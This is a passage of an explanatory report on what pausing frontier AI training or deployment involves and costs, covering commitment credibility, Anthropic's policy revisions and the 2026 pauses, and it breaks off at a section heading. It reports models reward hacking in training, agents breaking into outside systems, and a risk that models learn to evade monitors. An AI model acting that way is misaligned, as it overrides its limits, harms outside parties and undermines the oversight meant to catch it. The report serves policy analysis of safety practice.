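# Pausing a frontier AI training run or deployment: what it takes and what it costs

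## What gets paused, and what could make a pause costly

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, or Anthropic, which makes Claude. A pause is a halt to training or deployment for safety reasons, with the intention of resuming if stated conditions are met. Both companies carried out such pauses in 2026. Many of the practical details of a pause depend on how far along the model is when its developer stops.

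### One model, from pretraining to release

AI development runs through several stages, which overlap in practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field by more than 100 independent experts, lists data collection and cleaning first. Next is pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict very large amounts of text and other data. Pretraining takes weeks or months and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The training software adjusts the model's weights in response to its mistakes. Weights are numbers that set the strength of the connections between the model's simple processing units. They make up the trained model, and anyone with a copy of them can run it.

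Stopping at this stage halts work on all those chips. The work already done doesn't have to be lost, because developers save checkpoints, which are copies of a partly trained model from which they can resume the run. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives an example from a later stage of training. In February 2026, the company's staff saw that a model in training, Mythos Preview, was learning to earn rewards without doing the assigned tasks. They discarded three days of training, returned to a checkpoint from before the behavior appeared, changed the tasks and resumed training.

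That later stage is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the training software adjusts it according to how its attempts score. RL therefore involves a great deal of inference, the running of a model to produce output. The tasks take place in practice settings called "environments", where the model may write and execute code or use tools. It is therefore already acting on computer systems, and a badly sealed environment can let it reach systems outside. After OpenAI's models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI halted inference on its research computers for any run that could execute code or use tools with access to the internet, according to its paper *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Anthropic's halt was narrower, applying to the RL environments it judged to be higher risk.

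Developers alternate this training with tests of what the model can do and how it behaves. Some tests are themselves hazardous, because testing a model's hacking ability means having it hack something. Anthropic suspended outside parties' hacking tests of its unreleased models, and briefly suspended its own. But a developer that stops all testing can't collect the evidence that might justify starting again. OpenAI continued smaller training runs and tests to collect such evidence while it held back its largest run.

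Developers often deploy a model internally, for use by their own staff and systems, before any public release. Pausing internal deployment takes a working tool away from employees. OpenAI announced a partial pause of this kind on August 7, 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It said it was pausing internal activities with Astra, a model it had not yet released, that did not meet new security requirements. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that outsiders can see very little of this stage. A company could announce a halt to training and keep using its strongest model in-house, and the public might never learn of it.

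After public release, customers reach the model through an app or an interface that lets their own software send it requests. The weights stay on computers that the developer or its partners control, so the developer can cut off access, though someone still has to guard the stored weights. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, and because nobody can recall those copies, the developer can't cut off access to them.

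### Scope, length, decider and condition

"The company has paused" tells an outsider almost nothing without four further facts.

The scope of a pause may be a single run, a whole stage such as RL, all work on the strongest models, or a product. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's pause in August 2026 left other research and work on customer-facing products running. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, proposes a much wider pause, in which the government would order a temporary halt to all improvement of frontier models, including those that companies use only internally. One way to enforce this would be to let companies use their computers only to serve customers. Even then, companies would make a little progress, since they could stockpile training data beforehand and their engineers would keep finding ways to run existing models more cheaply.

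The scope of a pause also includes what the freed computers do. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that divides its computing between customers, research into stronger models, and safety research. In the paper's scenario, which uses assumed rather than measured figures, the shares are normally 45, 50 and 5 percent. During a pause, the developer could give all its computing to customers, or it could leave their share alone and move the 50 percent into safety research, raising that share to 55 percent. Both options stop research into stronger models, but only the second uses the time to make the developer's models safer. Neither deals with the model already in use. Gan separates the danger of advancing to a stronger model, which stops for as long as the pause lasts, from the danger of keeping the present model in use, which accumulates each month.

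Pauses vary widely in length. OpenAI halted RL on its latest models for two weeks. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) discusses an international halt that would lift only once humanity had justified confidence that advanced AI would not cause catastrophe, which would probably take years or decades. A normal schedule can have enough slack to absorb a two-week halt but not a year-long one, so evidence that a developer will accept two weeks is only weak evidence that it will accept a year.

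The decision to pause may fall to an engineer on duty, the company's leaders, or a government. Under the monitoring rules OpenAI adopted in August 2026, staff who receive a top-priority alert are expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. A pause is unilateral when one developer stops while its rivals carry on, and coordinated when several stop together or on a shared condition. Anthropic makes a similar distinction between putting safety before speed inside one company and slowing the whole field, which it believes takes verifiable coordination between government and industry.

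How long a pause lasts depends largely on the condition for resuming, which is often the vaguest part. Anthropic kept some environments shut until a person had reviewed them and others until an improved monitoring tool was ready, and an auditor could check whether either condition had been met. OpenAI wanted "more evidence of alignment" (evidence that the model behaves as intended) before it began its largest run, but gave no figure for how much would be enough. This kind of vagueness predates the 2026 pauses. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of developers' published safety policies, noted that one developer had committed to pause "when necessary" and called for more detail on what would trigger the pause and how it would proceed.

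### Interrupted, delayed, held or withdrawn

News coverage uses "pause" for four rather different events.

An interrupted run is one that the developer halts partway through, as OpenAI did with RL for those two weeks. The computers are already in use, and the engineers must save the model's state and later restart the run. In a delayed start, the developer decides to begin a planned run later. OpenAI's largest planned RL run was in this position in August 2026. A delayed start is easier to carry out, because there is nothing to interrupt and the developer may be able to use the computers for something else. It is also harder for outsiders to assess, because they rarely know the original schedule and cannot tell from the delay alone whether safety was the reason.

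In a held release, the developer has a model but keeps it from customers. OpenAI told the US government that it planned to delay Astra's release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The developer forgoes income it has not yet begun to earn, and its own staff can keep using the model unless it also restricts internal deployment.

Withdrawing a product affects customers who already have it. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing national security. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to disable both models for all customers as a result, while its other models stayed available. McCann (2026) reported in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* that the suspension lasted 19 days. The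 episode is good evidence of what a withdrawal costs, but it reveals little about whether a developer would choose one, because the government's order forced it.

### The kinds of cost

OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", without giving a sum. The costs that a pause can bring fall under six headings:

- Computers that stand idle still cost money, above all under a take-or-pay contract, in which the buyer pays for agreed capacity whether or not it uses it.
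- Investors, lenders and business partners have put in money on the expectation of new models, and they may react badly to a halt; Heath (2026), in *Will Anthropic slow down?*, guessed that a company with publicly traded shares would have faced a strong market reaction had it done what OpenAI did in August.
- Customers who have built their work around a model lose it, and the June withdrawal caused frustration across the cybersecurity and technology industries, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported.
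- Staff whose projects stop may leave, perhaps for a rival, unless the company finds them other work.
- The stored model stays valuable to thieves for as long as the pause lasts, and the developer must pay to protect something that earns it less, or nothing.
- Rivals keep working, so the developer's lead shrinks.

The harm from losing a lead depends on how large the lead was. Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* distinguishes "burning a lead", where a developer slows down but stays level or ahead, from "dropping out of the race", where it stops even though it will fall behind. A developer that burns its lead gains only as much time as the lead provides. Dropping out has no such limit, but those still in the race continue to create the danger that the developer stopped to avoid.

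### Promises that are sensible to make and costly to keep

If a developer promises to stop when its models become too dangerous, should anyone believe it? Economists and game theorists studied this sort of problem long before AI companies existed. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) asked how people can commit in advance to something they would rather not do when the time comes. His main case was the threat, which works by being believed and only hurts the person who made it if they have to carry it out.

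Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) identifies the same difficulty in government policy. Economists now call it time inconsistency, meaning that the plan that is best to announce today is no longer the best one to follow tomorrow. In the paper's example, a government wants nobody to build houses on a flood plain, so it declares that it will build no dams or levees. People would stay away if they believed the declaration, but they can see that once the houses are standing, the government will prefer to protect them. They therefore build, and the government pays for the levees. This happens even though the government weighs the whole future at every step, because nothing obliges it later to honour the expectations it wanted people to hold earlier.

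A company can benefit from promising to pause long before it has to keep the promise. Regulators may hold off, and cautious researchers may agree to join the company. Keeping the promise becomes hard later, when a test goes badly with a run half finished and customers waiting. By then the company already has the early benefits, so it can break a promise it made sincerely.

The parallel is imperfect because letting the houses flood helps nobody who lives in them, whereas stopping a truly dangerous run could be in the developer's own interest. Its owners and staff would suffer in a catastrophe along with everyone else. A developer is most tempted to continue when the evidence of danger is ambiguous or when it expects a rival to build the same thing anyway.

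A commitment is credible if whoever made it will still have reason to keep it, or be compelled to, when the time comes. The law can compel a company to keep a promise. Schelling noted that the legal privileges of corporations include the "right" to be sued, because nobody would lend to a company that couldn't be. Reputation can also give a company reason to keep its word, provided that outsiders can observe both the promise and the conduct. Schelling also thought that loopholes do great damage, because when someone crosses an ill-defined limit, both sides will find it convenient to agree that nobody did. And he saw an advantage in small steps, since a party that follows through on minor occasions becomes easier to believe about major ones. On that reasoning, a two-week pause makes a company's promise of a longer one somewhat more believable, though the company might well break its promise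 once it has more to lose by pausing.

Fixed rules also have drawbacks. *Rules vs. Discretion* (Buol and Vaughan, 2003) observes that discretion lets policymakers respond to problems that no rule foresaw, which is most valuable when the environment is highly uncertain, as it is in frontier AI. A rigid trigger could halt a harmless run or miss a danger that nobody anticipated. However, having discretion to pause doesn't commit a developer to pausing. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that its safety policy leaves it free to pause whenever it sees fit, but the clarification didn't oblige it to do so.

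Each item on the list therefore raises two separate questions: whether the developer can stop (feasibility) and whether it will (credibility). Feasibility depends on whether its engineers can restart the run and whether the company can pay its bills in the meantime. A pause can be feasible but not credible if the company could survive the losses but would rather not take them. Anything that reduces the losses from stopping, such as a reliable way to restart a run, makes a pause more feasible and also weakens the temptation to break a promise to pause.

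## Three views on whether a developer would really stop

Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised in writing to hold back models they can't make safe, but observers disagree about what those promises are worth. Some see a pause as a business decision, expensive but manageable for a company that prepares. Others think companies won't keep such promises once doing so costs them real money. A third view is that the promises matter less than they seem to, because a company that stops while its rivals carry on achieves little. Some people hold two of these views at once.

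### A cost that a company can plan for

Anthropic put the first view into writing in September 2023, in the original version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks. Anthropic (2023) defined a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Models with more dangerous abilities were assigned higher levels and needed stricter protections. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic committed to pausing the development of stronger models, or delaying their release, whenever it could build them but could not yet meet the safety requirements for their level. It called this commitment perhaps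 the most notable aspect of the policy in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the British government.

Anthropic also promised to manage its plans and finances so that it could support a pause in training, or a long delay between training and release, if either proved necessary. During a pause, it would work on the missing security or other protections. Its partners would keep the models they already had, which would have passed their safety tests, so the company could continue to earn money from them. Anthropic would check that its contracts with distributors were compatible with the policy, and it would document and test its procedures, including the one for pausing a training run after a warning sign.

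Anthropic also tried to make the moment of stopping predictable. Its policy measured a model's growth in "effective compute", which counts improvements in training methods as well as extra computing power. Anthropic would test a model each time its effective compute grew fourfold, even partway through a run, and it designed the tests to trigger while the model was still a sixfold increase short of the dangerous level. A model that narrowly missed the trigger at one test would therefore still be below the dangerous level at the next.

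If a test triggered, the next step depended on whether the protections for the higher level were ready. If they were, Anthropic would switch them on and continue training. If not, it would pause and investigate whether the test had been too cautious. If so, staff would write better tests and resume training, but if the model really was close to the next level, training would stay paused until the protections were in place. If a model had already passed the level, Anthropic would lock away its weights immediately, and senior staff would decide whether to delete them.

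On this view, stopping is an interruption of production, and a company that sees one coming can keep cash in reserve, write contracts that allow for it and have other work ready. The threat of a pause also did some good without Anthropic having to carry it out. The company activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, and it credits its Responsible Scaling Policy with pushing it to develop better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the later rewriting of the policy, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the filters needed work from many departments with other priorities. He believes the company would not have managed it without something like the policy. This is good evidence that a promise to pause can make a company prepare its safeguards, but weaker evidence that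 Anthropic would have stopped if the safeguards had been late.

The 2023 plan also had gaps. Anthropic named no sum to hold in reserve and no length of pause that it should be able to survive. Staff would decide whether a test was too cautious at the moment when a "yes" saved the company the most money. Anthropic has since dropped the financial promise. The governance commitments in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, include a review of major contracts for consistency with the policy but nothing about managing finances to support a pause.

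The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A High model could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm", while a Critical model could open up new ones. OpenAI commits to not deploying a High model until it has sufficiently minimized the risks. For a Critical model, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. If OpenAI lacked those safeguards, it would have to stop training to comply, so this is in effect a commitment to pause.

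OpenAI left open what the safeguards for a Critical model would be, according to the critical commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. The gap became pressing in August 2026, when OpenAI disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the Critical threshold for hacking ability. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that, with its largest run on hold, the company was preparing another version of the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that most of the existing document dated from 2023. OpenAI's pause supports the first view. But the company was still working out its rules for Critical models when it already had a model that might need them, which isn't the kind of preparation the first view describes.

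Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework, which Anthropic describes as broadly similar to its own original policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, counts 11 companies that followed Anthropic in adopting such a policy.

### Promises that give way

People who hold the second view point out that Anthropic changed the wording of its own commitment. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opened by describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless the company's protections kept the risks acceptable. Anthropic removed that language in version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026.

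Williams and Freund note that Anthropic also stopped specifying protections more than one level ahead. It moved a demanding security standard, meant to stop state-backed hackers from stealing a model's weights, from its own obligations to a list of recommendations for the whole industry. It also dropped a promise to explain, once a model could do the work of a junior researcher, how it had reduced the resulting risks to acceptable levels. The protections already in place stayed. In return, Anthropic committed to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals that it calls nonbinding.

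Anthropic had never promised to stop no matter what its rivals did. The 2023 policy allowed it to loosen the rules in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state racing toward imminent global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, let Anthropic lower its requirements if any other frontier developer was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to admit how high the overall risk was and press the US government to regulate. Williams and Freund observe that version 3.0 reverses the starting point. Anthropic used to start from strong protections that it could weaken if rivals' protections lagged, but it now starts from weaker ones that it will strengthen if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

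Anthropic had already relaxed smaller requirements when they became awkward. It finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and in the next version of the policy it extended the interval to six months. In May 2025, the same month it activated ASL-3, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic said that the three-month schedule had favoured frequent tests over thorough ones, and that few employees would be capable of such a theft. Both reasons are plausible, and the company tightened the policy elsewhere, for example by adding a threshold for models that speed up AI research. Still, a company that can rewrite its own rules will find it easiest to do so when a rule starts to constrain it. Under version 3.4, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board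 approves them after consulting a trust that Anthropic set up to help oversee the company.

Much of the anger over version 3.0 came from how Anthropic staff had described the earlier versions. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected the exchanges in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). When a critic complained that Anthropic hadn't made clear when it would pause, Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the company, answered that the conditions were "very clear" and that he was disappointed by such "exceedingly lazy takes". Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to the mast, as Odysseus had his crew tie him up so that he couldn't steer toward the sirens. Hubinger had also predicted a substantial chance that the commitments would one day force a pause. Habryka set up a prediction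 market on whether they would, and by April 2026 the market probability was about zero.

The critics drew different conclusions from this history:

- Habryka thought the old policy unworkable and agreed that Anthropic should drop it. He also thought the company should answer for breaking a promise that it ought never to have made.
- Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, said he could recall only one case in which an AI company's promise of an expensive safety measure had survived the arrival of the bill. That was when Demis Hassabis turned down higher offers for DeepMind and sold it to Google, which had agreed to an ethics board.
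- Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on catastrophic risks, said that people need commitments precisely for unfavourable conditions. He said that Anthropic and its staff had used theirs to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety, and to argue for voluntary rules at a time when governments were considering stricter ones.
- Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic now has only statements of intent. He gave it credit for announcing the change before it had to break the old rule, and said he would publicly admit he was wrong if the company ever carried out a long and costly pause.

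If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right about recruitment, the episode closely resembles Kydland and Prescott's flood plain example, because Anthropic benefited early on from being believed and then dropped the promise before it had to act on it. Some of its employees accept part of this. Drake Thomas, who reviewed drafts of version 3.0, wrote that many staff statements in 2023 and 2024 had made the commitments sound far more ironclad than they were, and that this showed poor judgement, including his own. Hubinger maintained that he had only said where the policy's lines were, not that they would never move.

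Anthropic says in its defence that the old promise had become a bad one. The company had expected its tests to show clearly when a model crossed a dangerous threshold, and they didn't. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial was also ambiguous, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available by the time they end. Governments had moved more slowly than the company hoped. One company might also be unable to achieve the strictest protections alone, since the research organisation RAND had judged in a study that the highest grade of security for model weights was "currently not possible".

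Karnofsky also expects Anthropic's Risk Reports to be more candid now that a bad finding no longer forces a pause. Under the old rules, a finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have forced a pause and badly damaged the company. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities or that protections were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, but he wanted to remove that pressure.

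This is a good argument against the old policy and some of the best evidence for the second view. A promise to pause can fail without anyone openly breaking it, because the people who decide whether the condition has been met work for the company that would lose by pausing. Karnofsky doubts that a policy like this will make any frontier company pause or slow down significantly on its own. Williams and Freund, who ended up fairly positive about version 3.0, had also thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. They prefer an honest policy to one the company wouldn't follow, but they worry that dropping the commitment makes Anthropic likelier to release a model with unacceptable risks, because it will face less scrutiny for doing so. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, raised a related concern, quoted by Mowshowitz, that without fixed thresholds danger could build up gradually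 without any single moment causing alarm.

Some pause language remains. Version 3.0 promised delays in two situations that depend on rivals. In its April 2026 clarification, Anthropic added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, and version 3.4 keeps that sentence. The sentence names no event that would require a pause, so outsiders can't use it to show that Anthropic should have paused and didn't.

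### Why stop if nobody else does?

Anthropic justified the change in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) as a response to a collective action problem, in which each party's sensible choice depends on what the others do. It argued that the danger to the public comes from all frontier developers together. If a careful developer stops and the others don't, the ones with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the strongest models. The world could end up less safe than before. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Futurism reported that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for the company to stop training models while competitors were "blazing ahead".

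The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no single company can slow down without regulators' involvement, according to Semafor. In April 2025, OpenAI announced that it might adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk model (*OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements*, 2025).

A natural objection is that people would tend to believe a company that stopped alone, because stopping would be a sacrifice. Williams and Freund think a pause could have shown how seriously Anthropic took the danger and spurred others to act. Karnofsky expects the opposite under present conditions. He describes a "grey zone", which begins when a developer can no longer show that its models are safe and lasts until it can convince other people that they're dangerous. He expects the industry to spend a long time in it. A company that paused there would look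 alarmist, he argues, and its rivals would probably find it easier to raise money and hire. He also thinks a company has more influence when it proposes a general slowdown while it's leading, much as a chess player who is winning can more credibly offer a draw. He can imagine circumstances in which pausing alone to sound the alarm would be the best option, but he doesn't think anyone can define them well enough in advance to commit to pausing.

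Karnofsky thinks some companies close behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. He disagrees with many advocates of coordination, who often describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which every company would rather they all stopped than all carried on, but each fears being the only one to stop. A reliable promise to stop if the others do could solve that problem, but it can't move a company that doesn't want the race to end. Only a government could make such a company stop.

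Anthropic nonetheless makes conditional promises in the policy's appendix on competitors. They apply to "highly capable" models, a category that version 3.4 ties to AI that could replace the company's own researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay development and deployment as needed until it has one or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
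| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument | To match or exceed the competitors' protections, and to delay as needed until it does |
| It has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better protection, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

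The first promise is what Carlsmith calls burning a lead, and it lasts only as long as the lead. The second would keep Anthropic from being the least careful company in an otherwise careful industry. Neither covers the case that worries people most, a close race in which some competitors are careless. The promises also require evidence that is hard to get. Karnofsky admits that Anthropic can't easily know how well its rivals protect their models, or even how capable their unreleased models are. He describes the appendix as a signal of intentions. He rejected a tougher version, under which Anthropic would pause unless it had evidence that competitors were taking the same precautions, because it might commit the company to a large sacrifice that did nobody any good.

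Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, restated the position in November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. He added in parentheses that if Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, it would stop. He does want the field to move more slowly, and he proposes legislation that would include speed limits on AI's self-improvement.

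The remark in parentheses doesn't fit easily with the rest of the third view. Amodei didn't make it conditional on what rivals do, but if stopping alone is pointless when a model might be dangerous, it's not obvious why it would make sense once Anthropic was sure. One answer is that the company would then be stopping in its own interest. That makes the promise believable but limits it to an extreme case. A company may spend years unsure whether its latest model is safe before it concludes that nobody can build AI safely, and Amodei's promise doesn't cover those years.

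### The same pause, judged twice

An example with invented figures shows how a company can sincerely promise a pause and later decide against it without changing its mind about the danger.

Suppose a developer writes a policy for a model that it expects to train in two years. Under the policy, it would pause for three months if tests showed a 10 percent chance that the model was seriously dangerous. A disaster would do the equivalent of $100 billion in harm to the company and the people whose welfare it takes into account. The pause can't prevent all of the expected harm, since a rival might cause the same disaster with a similar model. With rivals far behind, the developer estimates that pausing would prevent 80 percent of it. It expects the pause to cost $2 billion.

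The pause is worthwhile if the chance of danger, multiplied by the harm and by the share of that harm the pause prevents, exceeds the cost. Here the expected benefit is 0.10 × $100 billion × 0.80, or $8 billion, against a cost of $2 billion.

Two years later the test result is 10 percent, as imagined. But the company has since signed larger computing contracts and taken on more customers, so the pause would now cost $6 billion. A rival is only weeks behind, so pausing would prevent 30 percent of the expected harm.

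| | When the policy is written | On the day |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model is dangerous | 10% | 10% |
| Harm if it is | $100 billion | $100 billion |
| Share of the harm that a pause prevents | 80% | 30% |
| Expected harm prevented | $8 billion | $3 billion |
| Cost of the pause | $2 billion | $6 billion |
| Net value of pausing | +$6 billion | −$3 billion |
| Chance of danger at which a pause breaks even | 2.5% | 20% |

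The bottom row shows how ambiguous evidence can weaken the case for a pause. Suppose the company's testers disagree and could reasonably defend any figure from 5 to 15 percent. Every figure in that range justified a pause when the company wrote the policy, but none does on the day of the decision. Had the tests shown a clear 40 percent, the pause would have prevented $12 billion of expected harm and still been worth its cost. Amodei's promise to stop if AI proved impossible to build safely concerns clear cases like that one.

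Each view has its own remedy, and in the example any one of them would make pausing the better choice. The first view's remedy is preparation. If the company had prepared well enough to keep the cost at $2 billion, the pause would prevent $3 billion of harm. If the rival also agreed to pause and the share of harm prevented rose back to 80 percent, the pause would prevent $8 billion of harm at a cost of $6 billion. Someone who holds the second view would expect neither to happen and would want a penalty for breaking the promise. Any penalty above $3 billion, whether from a court, a regulator or departing customers, would make pausing cheaper than continuing.

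The arithmetic counts only the harm that the company bears or cares about. If the damage to everyone came to $1 trillion, the pause would prevent $30 billion of expected harm even on the day, so the public could want a pause that the company had good commercial reasons to refuse. The estimated chance of danger also isn't neutral, because the people who estimate it know what a high estimate would cost the company. This is the pressure that Karnofsky described.

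### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement is over questions of fact. The first is how much of the cost of a pause a developer can remove in advance. That depends on whether its engineers can restart an interrupted run cleanly, what its computing contracts oblige it to pay for, and how investors, customers and staff react. If most of the cost is unavoidable, planning for a pause won't achieve much.

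Another is how developers behave when they choose to pause and have to give something up to do it. The most direct evidence is the training pauses OpenAI and Anthropic carried out in 2026. These pauses are stronger evidence if the companies gave up something they wanted than if they stopped work they could easily postpone.

The third view depends heavily on how far ahead of its rivals a developer really is, and companies rarely have good information about this. It also depends on whether rivals would use a pause to catch up and whether companies could lawfully agree to stop together.

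The last question is who could hold a developer to its word. Anthropic changed its pause commitment with its own board's approval, and the main penalty was criticism. If investors, customers or governments would impose a heavier penalty, a written promise could still affect what a company does when the time comes to pause. But some of them may instead press the company to continue, in which case the second view is closer to the truth.

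## The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each halted or delayed training twice in the second half of 2026 and gave safety as the reason. Three of the four pauses followed incidents in which a model in training or under test took unauthorized actions on computer systems outside the company. The fourth, a delay to pretraining that Anthropic began in November, did not follow an incident. These pauses are the best available evidence of what a frontier developer does when pausing would set it back. The strength of that evidence depends on what each company stopped and how much it wanted to continue.

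### OpenAI's summer halt

In its announcement of August 18, OpenAI gave two reasons for slowing down. Its agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had attacked Hugging Face in July, and it had preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the Critical threshold for hacking. The attack probably prompted the halt to RL. OpenAI discovered the attack on July 20, and *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) dates the halt to late July. The company didn't reach its conclusion about Astra until August 7. OpenAI played down the link, telling reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

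The two-week figure covers only RL on OpenAI's latest models meant for release. Other work stopped for different periods. Right after the attack, OpenAI had also halted research jobs that could execute code or reach the internet through tools. It restored a more limited way to execute code "fairly quickly", then reviewed each job to decide whether it could safely resume. Some restarted under the new controls, and others needed changes first. On August 18, many jobs involving Astra or hacking research were still waiting to move to more secure systems, with priority given to safety and alignment work, and the largest planned RL run had not begun.

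OpenAI's products stayed on sale throughout. Some research continued too, including the Astra training and tests that already met the new requirements.

OpenAI seems to have described the two-week RL halt only after it ended, though some news reports implied that it was just starting. The technology site tbreak, citing the BBC, wrote that OpenAI "is pausing" RL on its latest models. But OpenAI's announcement used the past tense, and *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) placed the halt in July. The public did have some warning, because OpenAI had told Axios earlier in August that it was pausing some work because of Astra's hacking ability.

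OpenAI used the two weeks to tighten the security of its research environments, test them with attacks, and extend its monitoring to more of its work. The largest run was waiting for more evidence of alignment. OpenAI restarted frontier training in October after a further halt, but BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes the restart as covering the company's most advanced models in general and doesn't mention the largest run. OpenAI may have begun that run then, changed it or dropped it, so the length of this pause, possibly the company's longest, is unknown.

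OpenAI gave no total cost for its new security standards, but it estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing as the inference being monitored, although the proportion varies a good deal between jobs. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity for every token (a word or part of a word) it produces. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available. OpenAI requires this monitoring for RL and tests that involve tools, on any model at least as capable as one called Sol. For Astra, it requires monitoring of all inference with tools.

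The monitoring overhead continues after training restarts. If a job's monitored inference occupies 1,000 chips, monitoring occupies about 200 more. If the company has no spare chips and monitored inference alone sets the pace, a job that used to take ten weeks would take twelve. The added two weeks would be as long as the halt itself, and they would recur with every ten weeks' worth of work. Real training runs should slow down less, because part of their computing goes to adjusting the model's weights, and OpenAI's percentage applies only to inference. Even so, a developer that resumes under stricter conditions may eventually lose more time to those conditions than to the pause.

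### Anthropic's higher-risk environments

Anthropic's first pause followed three incidents that it reported on July 30 and another that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported on August 4. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) cites an Axios article of August 19 for the company's earlier argument that there would be no immediate need to pause as long as it followed its safety guardrails. Some of Anthropic's training had probably stopped by then, because the company disclosed on August 31 that it had paused higher-risk RL environments "for several weeks" and had since resumed most RL.

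The halt applied to those environments on models that Anthropic had not yet released, along with the hacking tests. Nolan (2026) wrote in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the company had paused "training of unreleased models", which is broader than the pause Anthropic described. Anthropic kept selling its products and released a new model, Fable 5.1, around the same time.

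Anthropic gave no start or end dates. It told Mills and Sabin that it paused some training environments to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, the sealed-off systems in which models work. For its hacking tests, it built a detector that blocks a suspicious action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. It then had to adapt the detector for reinforcement learning, because a model that scores lower when it is caught may learn to evade detection instead of learning to behave. Problems like this are one reason a halt can take weeks even when engineers already have a tool that works for another purpose.

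Anthropic gave no figure for the cost. Mills and Sabin mention in the same article that about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, but that reassignment began in April, months before the incidents, so the pause didn't cause it.

Both companies have pointed to their RL environments as one source of the misbehavior, as Nolan reported. Anthropic tested the idea by training a model on 80 real RL environments in which it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, the resulting model took harmful actions to complete its tasks. The same model before this training, and several that Anthropic had released, misbehaved less. The experiment shows that there was a safety reason to stop the RL environments and check them. It doesn't show that faulty environments caused the summer's incidents, and Anthropic says they can't be the only source of such problems.

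### OpenAI stops again

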